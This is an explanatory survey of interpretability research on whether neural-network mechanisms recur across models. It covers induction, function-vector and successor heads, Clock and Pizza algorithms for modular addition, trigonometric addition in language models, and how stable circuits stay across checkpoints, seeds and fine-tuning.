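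Olsson and colleagues gave two reasons for caution. Other mechanisms that combine heads across layers could form in the same window, and large models have room for more of them. The mechanism could also change later in training while the 0.4 gap stayed the same. Neither possibility affects the claim that induction heads exist. Heads that pass both tests were present at every size from two layers up. Tom Lieberum also reported likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B.

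### Present, but not doing the work first credited to it

"In-context learning" usually means that a model applies the pattern in several worked examples from its prompt, such as countries with their capitals, to a new case. This ability is more specific than a falling loss, but many researchers took induction heads to be the main mechanism behind it too. Yin and Steinhardt tested this claim in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

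The rival explanation was function-vector heads, which Todd and colleagues described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). Averaging each head's output over many prompts for one task, then adding the averages from several heads, gives a vector that can make the model perform the task without useful examples. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave the model ten examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

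Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. When Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads on each score, seven of the 12 models had no overlap, and the others had 5–15%. But the two scores are correlated, and in most models function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score. Ablating the top induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry function vectors, and it lowers accuracy on tasks with examples.

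To separate the effects of the two types of head, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They tested 19 tasks, none of which they had used to choose the heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the induction heads hurt accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating the function-vector heads still hurt it badly. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two types mattered about equally, and the difference grew with model size.

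The ranking was reversed on the older measure, which is based on loss at early and late tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from using one name for two measurements. The results for the smallest models are harder to reconcile. Yin and Steinhardt found that below 160 million parameters, removing either type of head affected the older measure no more than removing random heads did, but Olsson and colleagues had their best causal evidence in small models. The experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time and held the attention patterns of later heads fixed, and their clearest results come from models without MLP blocks.

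Induction scores hardly vary with model size. A survey that checked only whether induction heads exist would find them in both the 70-million-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter one, but would miss that their causal contribution to performance on tasks with examples shrinks to nearly nothing in the larger model. Because the motif recurs without the same causal importance, Yin and Steinhardt count their results against strong versions of universality.

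Induction heads may still matter for how the ability develops. In the Pythia models, they appear around training step 1,000 of 143,000, when accuracy on tasks with examples also begins to rise. Function-vector heads appear around step 16,000. Many of them start out with high induction scores that later decline, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They conjecture that induction helps the model develop the more complex mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs throughout, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still lowers accuracy a lot, which is evidence against this alternative. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form.

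Induction heads remain essential on tasks closer to copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on predicting synthetic token sequences. Ablating all the induction heads lowered performance to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and severely impaired one with 3 billion. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

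The random-token test also helps to tell the two types apart. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues found that the heads with the largest effect attend to the answers in the worked examples, as an induction head might. Several heads that had this pattern and a relatively large effect did not show the pattern on repeated random tokens. Someone who looked only at attention on ordinary prompts would probably have called them induction heads.

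### The same motif without attention heads

Mamba is a harder test of whether the motif recurs because it is a language model without attention heads. Each of its layers keeps a running memory, called the state, which it updates at every token. Before a token enters the state, a small filter called a convolution mixes it with the three tokens before it. Information can therefore travel a short distance through the convolution and a long distance through the state.

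*Towards Universality* used path patching to study how a 24-layer Mamba with 130 million parameters completes A B … A with B. The paper replaced activations with those from a text in which a different token followed the first A, and measured the effect on the logit of B. Replacing the state just before the second A had the largest effect in layer 17, a weaker one in layer 20, and little effect in most other layers. The paper also found that the information enters layer 17's state at the token after B. At that position the convolution covers both A and B, and corrupting either one changed the logit significantly.

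In the transformer, the previous-token head writes the mark at B itself. Mamba stores the pair one position later, which the paper calls "Off-by-One". The architecture doesn't require this delay, because the convolution already covers A when the model processes B. The team saw the same delay in an early look at how Mamba identifies the indirect object, and they don't know what the delay is for.

They conclude that the two models implement the same algorithm, but add that they showed the circuits' similarity only qualitatively. The conclusion also requires a description of the motif that doesn't mention attention heads, because Mamba has none. One that fits both models is "store each token together with the one before it, and look up the pair when the earlier token returns". The team arrived at its shared description after seeing both circuits, so testing that description on a third architecture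 would be fairer.

They also compared the features of Mamba and Pythia 160M using sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. For every Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated best with it over a million tokens, and these correlations averaged 0.74. The average was 0.76 between Pythia and a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, and 0.81 between two autoencoders trained on the same model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average only slightly more than changing the seed did. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, so the average is weaker evidence about complex ones.

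### Successor heads

Like induction heads, successor heads turn up in many models. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe them in *Successor Heads* as heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". To test a head without prompts, they pass a token through the model's first MLP block, then through the matrices that determine what the head copies, and read off the logits. If "Monday" gives "Tuesday" a higher logit than any other day, the head passes for that token. A head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half the tokens in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers up to 200, months and letters.

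By this test, successor heads exist in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but GPT-2 Large has none. How well the heads generalise also varies. The Pythia models tested did well on Roman numerals, which the definition left out, but the original Llama 7B did poorly. Gould and colleagues claim only a weak form of universality.

*Successor Heads* examines one head in Pythia 1.4B in detail. Its successor score is eight times that of the next-best head in the model. On all 64 prompts that called for the next number in a list, removing this head's direct effect on the output lowered the logit of the right answer more than removing any other head's did. On ordinary text, the same head also helps to complete acronyms, copy earlier tokens and predict numbers larger than one already mentioned. Counting up accounted for only about 38% of the reduction in loss that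 the head provided. "Successor head" therefore describes one job that recurs across models, and the heads that do it may also do others.

### Why a match is easier to find in a larger model

Both surveys look through all of a model's heads and report that at least one fits. This kind of claim gets easier to satisfy as models grow. If each head has a probability p of passing a test by chance, independently of the others, then among n heads

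P(at least one passes) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one head in 1,000 passes the test by chance, the probability of at least one match is about 13% for GPT-2 small (144 heads), 64% for Llama 2 7B (1,024 heads) and 99% for Chinchilla 70B (5,120 heads). Someone who tested increasingly large models would therefore find the "motif" in nearly all of the largest ones, even if it didn't exist.

Accidental matches are a bigger problem for motifs with two roles, because the number of pairs of heads grows faster than the number of heads. If one pair in a million fits by chance, we should expect 0.01 accidental matches among GPT-2 small's ten thousand pairs and 13 among Chinchilla's thirteen million.

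How much this matters depends on the threshold. A prefix-matching score of 0.8 is almost 60 times what even attention would give, so a head is unlikely to reach it by accident. Looser criteria are more prone to false matches. Taking the top 2% of heads, for example, always produces about three heads in GPT-2 small and 20 in Llama 2 7B, whether or not any of them does what the score is meant to measure. One remedy is to make the threshold stricter as the number of heads grows. To keep the overall chance of a false match at 5%, each head's chance of passing by accident can be no more than about 1 in 2,900 in GPT-2 small and 1 in 100,000 in Chinchilla.

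Averaging over many random sequences removes matches caused by measurement noise. It doesn't rule out heads that reliably show the pattern but contribute nothing to the behaviour. Ruling those out requires intervening on the model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), another single-author preprint, combines several controls. Xu divides each head's attention to the induction target by the attention the target would get if attention were spread evenly, and requires a ratio of at least 50. To see what ratios arise without induction, Xu repeats the measurement 500 times per model with a randomly chosen target position. Xu also uses the matched-random control and removes all the heads in the candidates' layers to show how much damage is possible.

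Xu reports that a circuit of three to six induction heads passed these checks in every model tested, from one with 51 million parameters to one with 7 billion, of which about 1 billion are active at a time. Before any ablation, the three largest models predicted the right token in only 1–5% of 2,000 test sequences, which left little performance for ablation to reduce. For OLMo 1B that is 20 sequences, so the causal evidence for that model is limited even though the controls are good.

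## How the level of description decides the answer: addition in small and large models

Transformers and Mamba share the induction motif only if its description leaves out attention heads. Addition shows more clearly how much depends on the description, because researchers have worked out in detail how some small networks add. They can describe one network at several levels of detail and check which descriptions also fit other networks.

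### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This means the count goes back to zero at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and soon memorised them. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a late jump that researchers call "grokking".

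The team then worked out the algorithm from the weights. The network treats each number as an angle, adds the two angles and checks which answer matches the total. For a modulus P and a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/P. The steps are:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle:
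   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)
   which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

For example, on an ordinary clock, P = 12, k = 1, and each hour is 30°. To add 10 and 3, we start from 300° (cosine 0.5, sine −0.866) and 90° (cosine 0, sine 1). Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.5·0 − (−0.866)·1 = 0.866 and a sine of −0.866·0 + 0.5·1 = 0.5, which are the cosine and sine of 30°, or one o'clock. In step 3, the candidate 1 scores 0.866·0.866 + 0.5·0.5 = 1, while 2 scores 0.866 and 7 scores −1.

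With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency gives the right answer a score only slightly higher than the closest wrong answers. At k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. At frequency 14, consecutive numbers are about 45° apart instead of 3°. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5, its neighbours score about −2, and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

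When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing, and removing all the others slightly improved its performance. They also replaced the network's logits with a weighted sum of the five cosine terms from step 3. The sum explained 95% of the variance in the logits and predicted the answers slightly better than the network.

### Clock and Pizza

Step 2 requires the network to multiply two cosines, which a transformer can do because it has attention. To find out what happens without it, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two types of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. The ordinary transformer used Nanda's algorithm, which they call the Clock, while the one with constant attention used a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

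Both place the numbers on circles, but the Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, at an angle of 15° and a distance of 0.26 from the centre, if the radius is 1. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is at the same angle and a distance of 0.97. All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on this one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. It needs absolute values for this, which are easy for an MLP block, and no multiplication. The two algorithms give candidate c these logits:

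Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It drops to zero when the two numbers are opposite each other, so a one-circle Pizza can't distinguish 3 + 9 from 2 + 8. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. The ordinary transformer got 100% with three. When they fitted both formulas to the constant-attention network's logits one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 75%.

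So a small change in the network's design changed the algorithm it learned. Zhong and colleagues report sharp transitions between the Clock and the Pizza as they varied the network's width and the strength of its attention. Some of their networks used neither algorithm and placed the numbers on a line or a more complicated curve. The Clock and the Pizza both have the motif if it is defined as "put the numbers on circles and favour the answer that matches the combined angle", but only the Clock has it if it is defined as "multiply sines and cosines to add the angles".

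### One description for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that a number's remainders on division by 7 and by 13 determine it modulo 91. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13.

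According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks do something similar but less exact. Most first-layer neurons follow a wave of a single frequency in each input. Each of these neurons is active for answers that lie close together on its frequency's circle. Modulo 66, a neuron of frequency 11 responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder on division by 6. Because 67 is prime, no two numbers coincide on the circle modulo 67, but the neuron still responds to numbers that are close together on it. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and the network outputs the number with the most combined support.

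The team first hypothesized that networks learn the exact theorem. They dropped this hypothesis when they saw that networks often learned only one frequency that divides the modulus, along with others that don't. They then widened the description until it covered both kinds of frequency, but a motif claim needs a description fixed in advance.

What makes their result more than a change of wording is that the wider description led to a new prediction, that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus. If a network adds up m randomly chosen frequencies, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score, provided that

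m > (2·ln n − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For a lead of 10% with a probability of 90%, six frequencies are enough at n = 113 and 13 at n = 1,000,000. The counts that McCracken and colleagues measured in Clock networks, Pizza networks and MLPs did grow logarithmically. The prediction holds for networks that learn their own embeddings or have more than one hidden layer. MLPs with neither use about n/2 frequencies, and the team doesn't know why the number falls so sharply.

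*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a similar unification, hypothesizing that all these networks compute the same geometric map, from a pair of angles to their sum, through different intermediate steps. Periodic features also appear outside transformers and MLPs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

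Researchers can also miss a shared algorithm because they measure it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use all frequencies, which suggested that they work differently from networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that researchers had applied the wrong transform. Modulo 7, every nonzero number is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network uses only a few frequencies, and its algorithm is again addition on a circle.

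### Weak and strong universality

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested networks on group composition, a broader family of tasks that includes modular addition. A mathematical group is a set of actions in which doing any two in a row is equivalent to doing a single action from the set. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five cards form a group. Given two rearrangements, a and b, the network must name the single rearrangement equivalent to doing b and then a.

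Mathematicians can describe a group by a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each action a so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining actions. Chughtai and colleagues propose that networks look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and score each candidate c by

logit of c = trace( ρ(a) · ρ(b) · ρ(c⁻¹) )

where c⁻¹ is the action that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace comes to 2·cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the score in step 3 above, so each frequency is one representation.

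Most groups have several basic representations that a network could use. For the five cards, one is the sign, which records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, so it can rule out only half of the 120 answers. Another is the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices and can identify the answer by itself. In the network the team studied most closely, these two explained 85% of the variance in the logits.

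They then trained 50 networks on this task from different random starts. The sign and standard representations were the most common, but some networks learned others, and one representation never appeared. The number of representations each network learned also varied, and was most often two. They also trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four random starts each, and every network fitted the algorithm. The transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the MLPs, although they had more parameters.

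Chughtai and colleagues take these results as evidence for the weak version of the universality hypothesis and against the strong version. In the strong version, models with similar training all learn the same features and circuits. In the weak version, the models share only general principles, and it is partly arbitrary which features and circuits a particular model uses to implement them.

The case for weak universality depends on describing the shared algorithm correctly, and researchers disagree about the right description. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) analyzed networks trained to combine rearrangements of five and six objects. They concluded that the networks break the task down by subgroups (smaller groups inside the full one) rather than multiplying matrices. McCracken and colleagues agree, and conjecture that their own looser description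 will cover every group. But they tested it only on modular addition, and rely on Stander's results for the rearrangements.

### Addition in language models

Language models do ordinary addition, which they learn from general text. The circles used for modular addition could still be useful to them, because the last digit of a sum is its remainder when divided by 10. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that the models represent numbers with periodic features. According to the paper, MLP layers mainly use low frequencies to approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly use high frequencies to determine details such as whether the answer is even.

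Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters, on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They describe the representation of a number as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 37 + 48, the two numbers are at 252° and 288° on the circle of period 10. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where numbers ending in 5 are. Adding the angles on the circle of period 100 gives the position of 85 in the same way.

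To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in activations for the right one. Patching in the real activation at the best layer raised the logit of the right answer by 8.3. A substitute built only from the nine helix terms raised it by 7.2, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.1. In GPT-J, a few attention heads move the helices for a and b to the final token, the MLP blocks in layers 14–18 build a helix for a + b, and later blocks convert it into an answer. In the earlier paper, attention did the modular part instead, but that paper mainly studied a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, so the two models may add differently.

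Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock. The circles appear again, and so does a representation of the sum on those circles, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. That step distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. A Pizza network also produces a vector that points at the angle of a + b, though it is shorter for some pairs, so finding such a vector does not show which algorithm produced it. They also allow that the Clock could be one of several methods working together.

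The frequencies differ from those in the small networks. Modulo a prime, relabeling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, so nothing in the task favors 14 over 15. Language models learn from text written in base 10, which favors periods such as 10 and 100. As a result, the frequencies in these three language models are more alike than those in small networks trained on the same task from different random starts.

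Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, described GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two Llama 3 models at the level of individual neurons and concluded that they use no single algorithm for arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the later half of the model were enough for most of its arithmetic. The team could match 91% of these neurons to simple rules, such as "active when the first number is even" or "active when the result is between 150 and 180". For 226 − 68, both rules apply, and each relevant neuron adds a little to the logit of 158. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

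The researchers tested the rules by switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums where the rule applied, and by less on other sums. The drop is only partial because several rules support each answer. Rules about even numbers and remainders resemble what happens in the small networks, where neurons also respond to groups of numbers with similar remainders. Rules about ranges, such as 150 to 180, have no counterpart in the small networks, and the small networks' division into a few frequencies that together determine the answer does not recur in the large models.

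The two accounts cover two of the same models and conflict less than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J respond periodically to a, b and a + b, mostly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that responds to even numbers is therefore a heuristic when viewed alone, but also a reading of the period-2 circle in the whole representation. Nikankin and colleagues accept the periodic features but call them a partial view, because many other features also contribute. Neither account is complete. Replacing the important neurons in GPT-J with helix-based substitutes gave only about 75% of the original performance, and Nikankin and colleagues defined their categories of heuristics by eye.

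*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how learned features affect one another on a given prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. A blog review of the paper describes the addition features as a lookup table. One feature, for example, is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. Like the small networks, the model works out a remainder, here modulo 10. But a table with an entry for each pair of digits is a different mechanism from a rotation, which handles all pairs by one rule, even though the two give identical answers.

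More recent work has tested a language model on the small networks' task, modular addition. Adding hours, weekdays or months is modular addition with a modulus of 24, 7 or 12. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B does this in two steps. It first adds in base 10, using periodic features, and then converts the sum to the right period. To find the month five months after October, it would add 10 and 5 to get 15, then convert 15 to March. The small networks do modular addition in one step, on circles that fit the modulus. The paper warns that the mechanism may be specific to Llama 3.1 8B, the only model it studied.

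*Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares number representations across language models and reports that periodic structure is universal, but that whether a simple linear rule can separate numbers by their remainder depends on the training data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer. It also reports on models trained from scratch on addition. When numbers took up several tokens, each token of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000, and the models learned circles. When every number was a single token, several strategies worked, and whether the models learned circles varied with the optimizer.

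### What a looser description gives up

The findings on addition fit descriptions at four levels of detail:

| Description | Where it holds | What it predicts about a new network |
|---|---|---|
| The network represents numbers by periodic features | Most small networks for modular arithmetic; the language models above | Some frequencies will stand out |
| Several frequencies each narrow down the answer | Clock, Pizza and MLP networks for modular addition | The number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus |
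| The network adds angles by multiplying sines and cosines | Clock networks; perhaps some language models | It will be no worse at pairs that are opposite each other on a circle |
| The same, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | One trained network | Removing these five will reduce it to guessing |

Each description rules out more networks than the one above it, so it is less likely to recur but more informative where it does. For example, a network that adds modulo 113 has 56 distinct frequencies available, so the second-to-last row, "it uses five of them", leaves about 3.8 million possible sets. The full list in the last row leaves only one. A researcher can use that list immediately, but only in the network it came from.

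Two people can therefore agree on all the experiments and still disagree about whether the addition motif transfers from small networks to large ones, if they have different rows in mind. Every language model tested fits the description in the top row. But nobody has isolated the multiplication in the third row in a language model, and Llama 3.1 8B adds weekdays by a different method. A researcher who expected it to add them in one step on a circle of period 7 would have been wrong. "Periodic features" was correct, but the researcher could not have predicted from it that the periods would be those of base 10.

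A loose description can regain some predictive value if it comes with conditions. For example, the claim that models that add numbers learn circles is false for some networks. Limiting it to models where numbers span several tokens makes it cover fewer models, but a researcher can then start by checking the tokenizer, which takes far less work than searching the model for a circuit.

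## Whether the same components recur across checkpoints, seeds and model families

A list of attention heads is as specific as a list of five frequencies, so there is no reason to expect it to fit every other model. How much of it carries over depends on how closely the two models are related. Two checkpoints of one training run share most of their history, and a fine-tuned model shares everything up to the start of fine-tuning with its base model. Two runs with different random seeds share only a design and a data set, and models from different companies may share neither.

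### Measuring overlap

The usual score for agreement between two sets of components is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a researcher lists the ten most important heads in GPT-2 small, does the same for a fine-tuned copy, and finds six heads on both lists. Together the lists contain 14 different heads, so their Jaccard similarity (J) is 6/14, or about 0.43.

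That agreement is far above chance if the heads can come from anywhere in the network, although it looks mediocre. Two random sets of ten from 144 heads share 10 × 10 / 144, or about 0.7 heads, on average. Their average J is about 0.04, and they share six or more heads less than once in 200,000 draws. The chance level rises if the heads can come from only a small part of the network. If both lists come entirely from the same two layers, which hold 24 heads, random sets share about four heads on average, and six or more about one time in eight.

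When the chance level is hard to calculate, a researcher can measure it. Wilam did this for sets of neurons that respond to keywords of the programming language Rust, in one layer of the code model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Nine keywords related to types and traits had an average pairwise J of 0.535, while 10,000 random groups of nine keywords averaged 0.112. A group of keywords for control flow and modules averaged 0.129, which is not significantly above chance (p = 0.29), though without the baseline it could be mistaken for a small but real overlap.

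Jaccard overlap also falls when one set is larger than the other, even if the larger set contains the smaller one. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found 42 important neurons at one checkpoint of a model and 21 at a later one, all of them among the 42. Jaccard overlap is therefore only 0.5. They instead divide the number of shared neurons by the size of the smaller set, which gives 100%.

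Head numbers are arbitrary, so two separately trained models could have identical circuits and a J near chance. A low J is therefore evidence of different components only if the models share a weight history.

### One model during training

Yao and colleagues traced such a history for subject–verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. They studied the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter one. They counted an answer as correct only if the model preferred the right verb for both the singular and the plural version of a sentence. All 11 models learned this within the first 2,000 of their 143,000 training steps. The 1-billion-parameter model was 99.0% accurate at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end.

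To score a head, the team measured G, the logarithm of how many times more probable the right verb is than the wrong one. They then intervened on the head in two ways:

necessity = (G − G with the head's output averaged) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with the head's output from the other sentence) / (G − G for the other sentence)

"The other sentence" is the version with the opposite subject, and G always compares the same two verbs in the same order. In the finished 1-billion-parameter model, G is 3.48 for the original sentence and −3.48 for the other. Replacing the output of head 13.7 with its average lowers G to 1.15, so the head's necessity is 2.33/3.48, or 67%. Replacing it with the head's output from the other sentence lowers G to −1.25, so its sufficiency is 4.73/6.96, or 68%. The head's score is the lower of the two, 67%.

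Three heads did most of the work in this model, but their shares changed greatly during training:

| Training step | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | below 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Someone who found head 15.7 at step 2,000 and intervened on it in the finished model would see almost no effect, although the model's behaviour had hardly changed between those two checkpoints.

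None of the 11 models had the same three top-scoring heads at step 2,000 and at the end, but the turnover was not always complete. The 1-billion model kept one of its three, so J is 1/5. The heads in third place scored only 7.2% and 6.4%, so it matters little that one replaced the other. Lists of three are also too short to show much, since two random sets of three from this model's 128 heads share at least one head about 7% of the time.

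The leading head is more informative. In four of the ten smaller runs, the same head led at both checkpoints, and in one of these its score rose from 80% to 88%. If the final leader were chosen at random, each run would have a 1 in 384 chance of keeping its leader. In the other six runs and in the 1-billion model, a different head took over. Within a model, leading heads therefore keep their role far more often than chance would predict, but a researcher can't assume that a particular head will do so.

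Neurons at the subject position persisted better. For every checkpoint, the team looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that reached at least 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. In the 1-billion-parameter model, this set shrank from about 555 neurons at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then grew to 41 at step 50,000 and ended at 31. Of the final 31 neurons, 29 had been in the set at step 50,000.

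These neurons' connections changed. To see which head a neuron acts through, the team altered the neuron's activation, then repeated the change while holding fixed what one head reads from that position. Any effect that disappeared the second time must have passed through that head. The important neurons acted mainly through head 15.7 early in training and mainly through head 13.7 by the end. A list of neurons can therefore match well across checkpoints even when the circuit does not, because a circuit also includes the connections.

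A model's behaviour can reveal little about which components produce it. In one of the smaller runs, after a sudden jump in loss, the final set of 30 neurons included none of the 12 that had mattered at step 50,000, yet accuracy on agreement did not drop with the jump. A second run with a similar jump lost much of its ability and had to relearn it, and only one of its earlier 35 neurons was in its final set.

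These results cover one grammatical task in English in one family of models. Tigges and colleagues had already seen heads replace one another in Pythia models on several tasks, including the indirect-object task, while the algorithm stayed the same.

### Fine-tuned versions of one model

Fine-tuning starts from a finished model and usually involves much less training, so we should expect less turnover. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* using entity tracking, a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and must then name the contents of one box. They compared Llama 7B with several fine-tuned versions, including one trained on arithmetic that had become much better at entity tracking.

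The original model and its fine-tuned versions mostly used the same circuit. This circuit outperformed the whole original model when run by itself in the fine-tuned models. To find out what fine-tuning had improved, the team copied activations from a fine-tuned model into the same components of the original, which is possible only because the two models share a weight history. The improvement came mainly from better handling of information about the correct object's position.

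This agrees with the results for the Qwen2.5 models that answer from supplied text, where the top-eight lists of the base and fine-tuned models had a J of at least 7/9 (0.78). Llama 7B and the Qwen2.5 models had finished pretraining before fine-tuning began. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, too, most of the change came early, and head 13.7 ranked first at every checkpoint from step 18,000 on. A head list is therefore a reasonable starting point for a fine-tuned version of a fully pretrained model, but it carries over much less reliably between an early checkpoint and a late one.

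### Different seeds and sizes

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers rarely check whether a circuit reappears when a model is retrained. Without that check, researchers can't tell whether a published circuit is universal or peculiar to one training run.

To compare retrained models, researchers can use the five bases for pairing components that Trott lists, which he calls axes of correspondence:

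| Axis | Two components correspond if they | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | meet the same definition of what they do | Both continue repeated sequences |
| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training | Both form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | sit at a similar depth | Both are halfway through the layers |
| Relational | interact with other components in the same way | Both read from a previous-token head |
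| Configurational | occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations | Both have similar weights |

The axes other than function can strengthen the case for a match or show how two models differ. The circuit claim defined earlier requires a match on the functional and relational axes, as well as similar causal weight, which is not one of his axes. It doesn't require components to form at the same time or sit at the same depth. By his account, induction heads match across models on every axis except the configurational one.

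Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads. He took nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and gave them sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in training. A head's score for a sentence of n tokens is its average attention from each token to the one before:

R = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ attention(i → i − 1), for i from 2 to n

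A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1. For every model and checkpoint, Trott recorded the highest score of any head.

The highest score rose steeply between about 512 and 2,000 steps in all four sizes, after roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve that takes only the training step as input explained 95% of the variance across all models and seeds. The average correlation between training curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two models of different sizes. The larger models formed these heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher maximum scores.

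In every model the score starts low, rises and levels off, so a shared curve fits well as long as the rise comes at about the same time. The R² therefore doesn't show 95% agreement about the heads. All the models also saw the same training data. Larger models may have higher peaks simply because they have more heads.

Positions were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across the four sizes, attention to previous tokens showed some sign of peaking in the middle layers and was lower on average in later layers. Trott concludes that these heads are systematic in when they appear but not in where. He measured only attention and did not test whether removing a head changes the output, so these heads are only candidates for the role.

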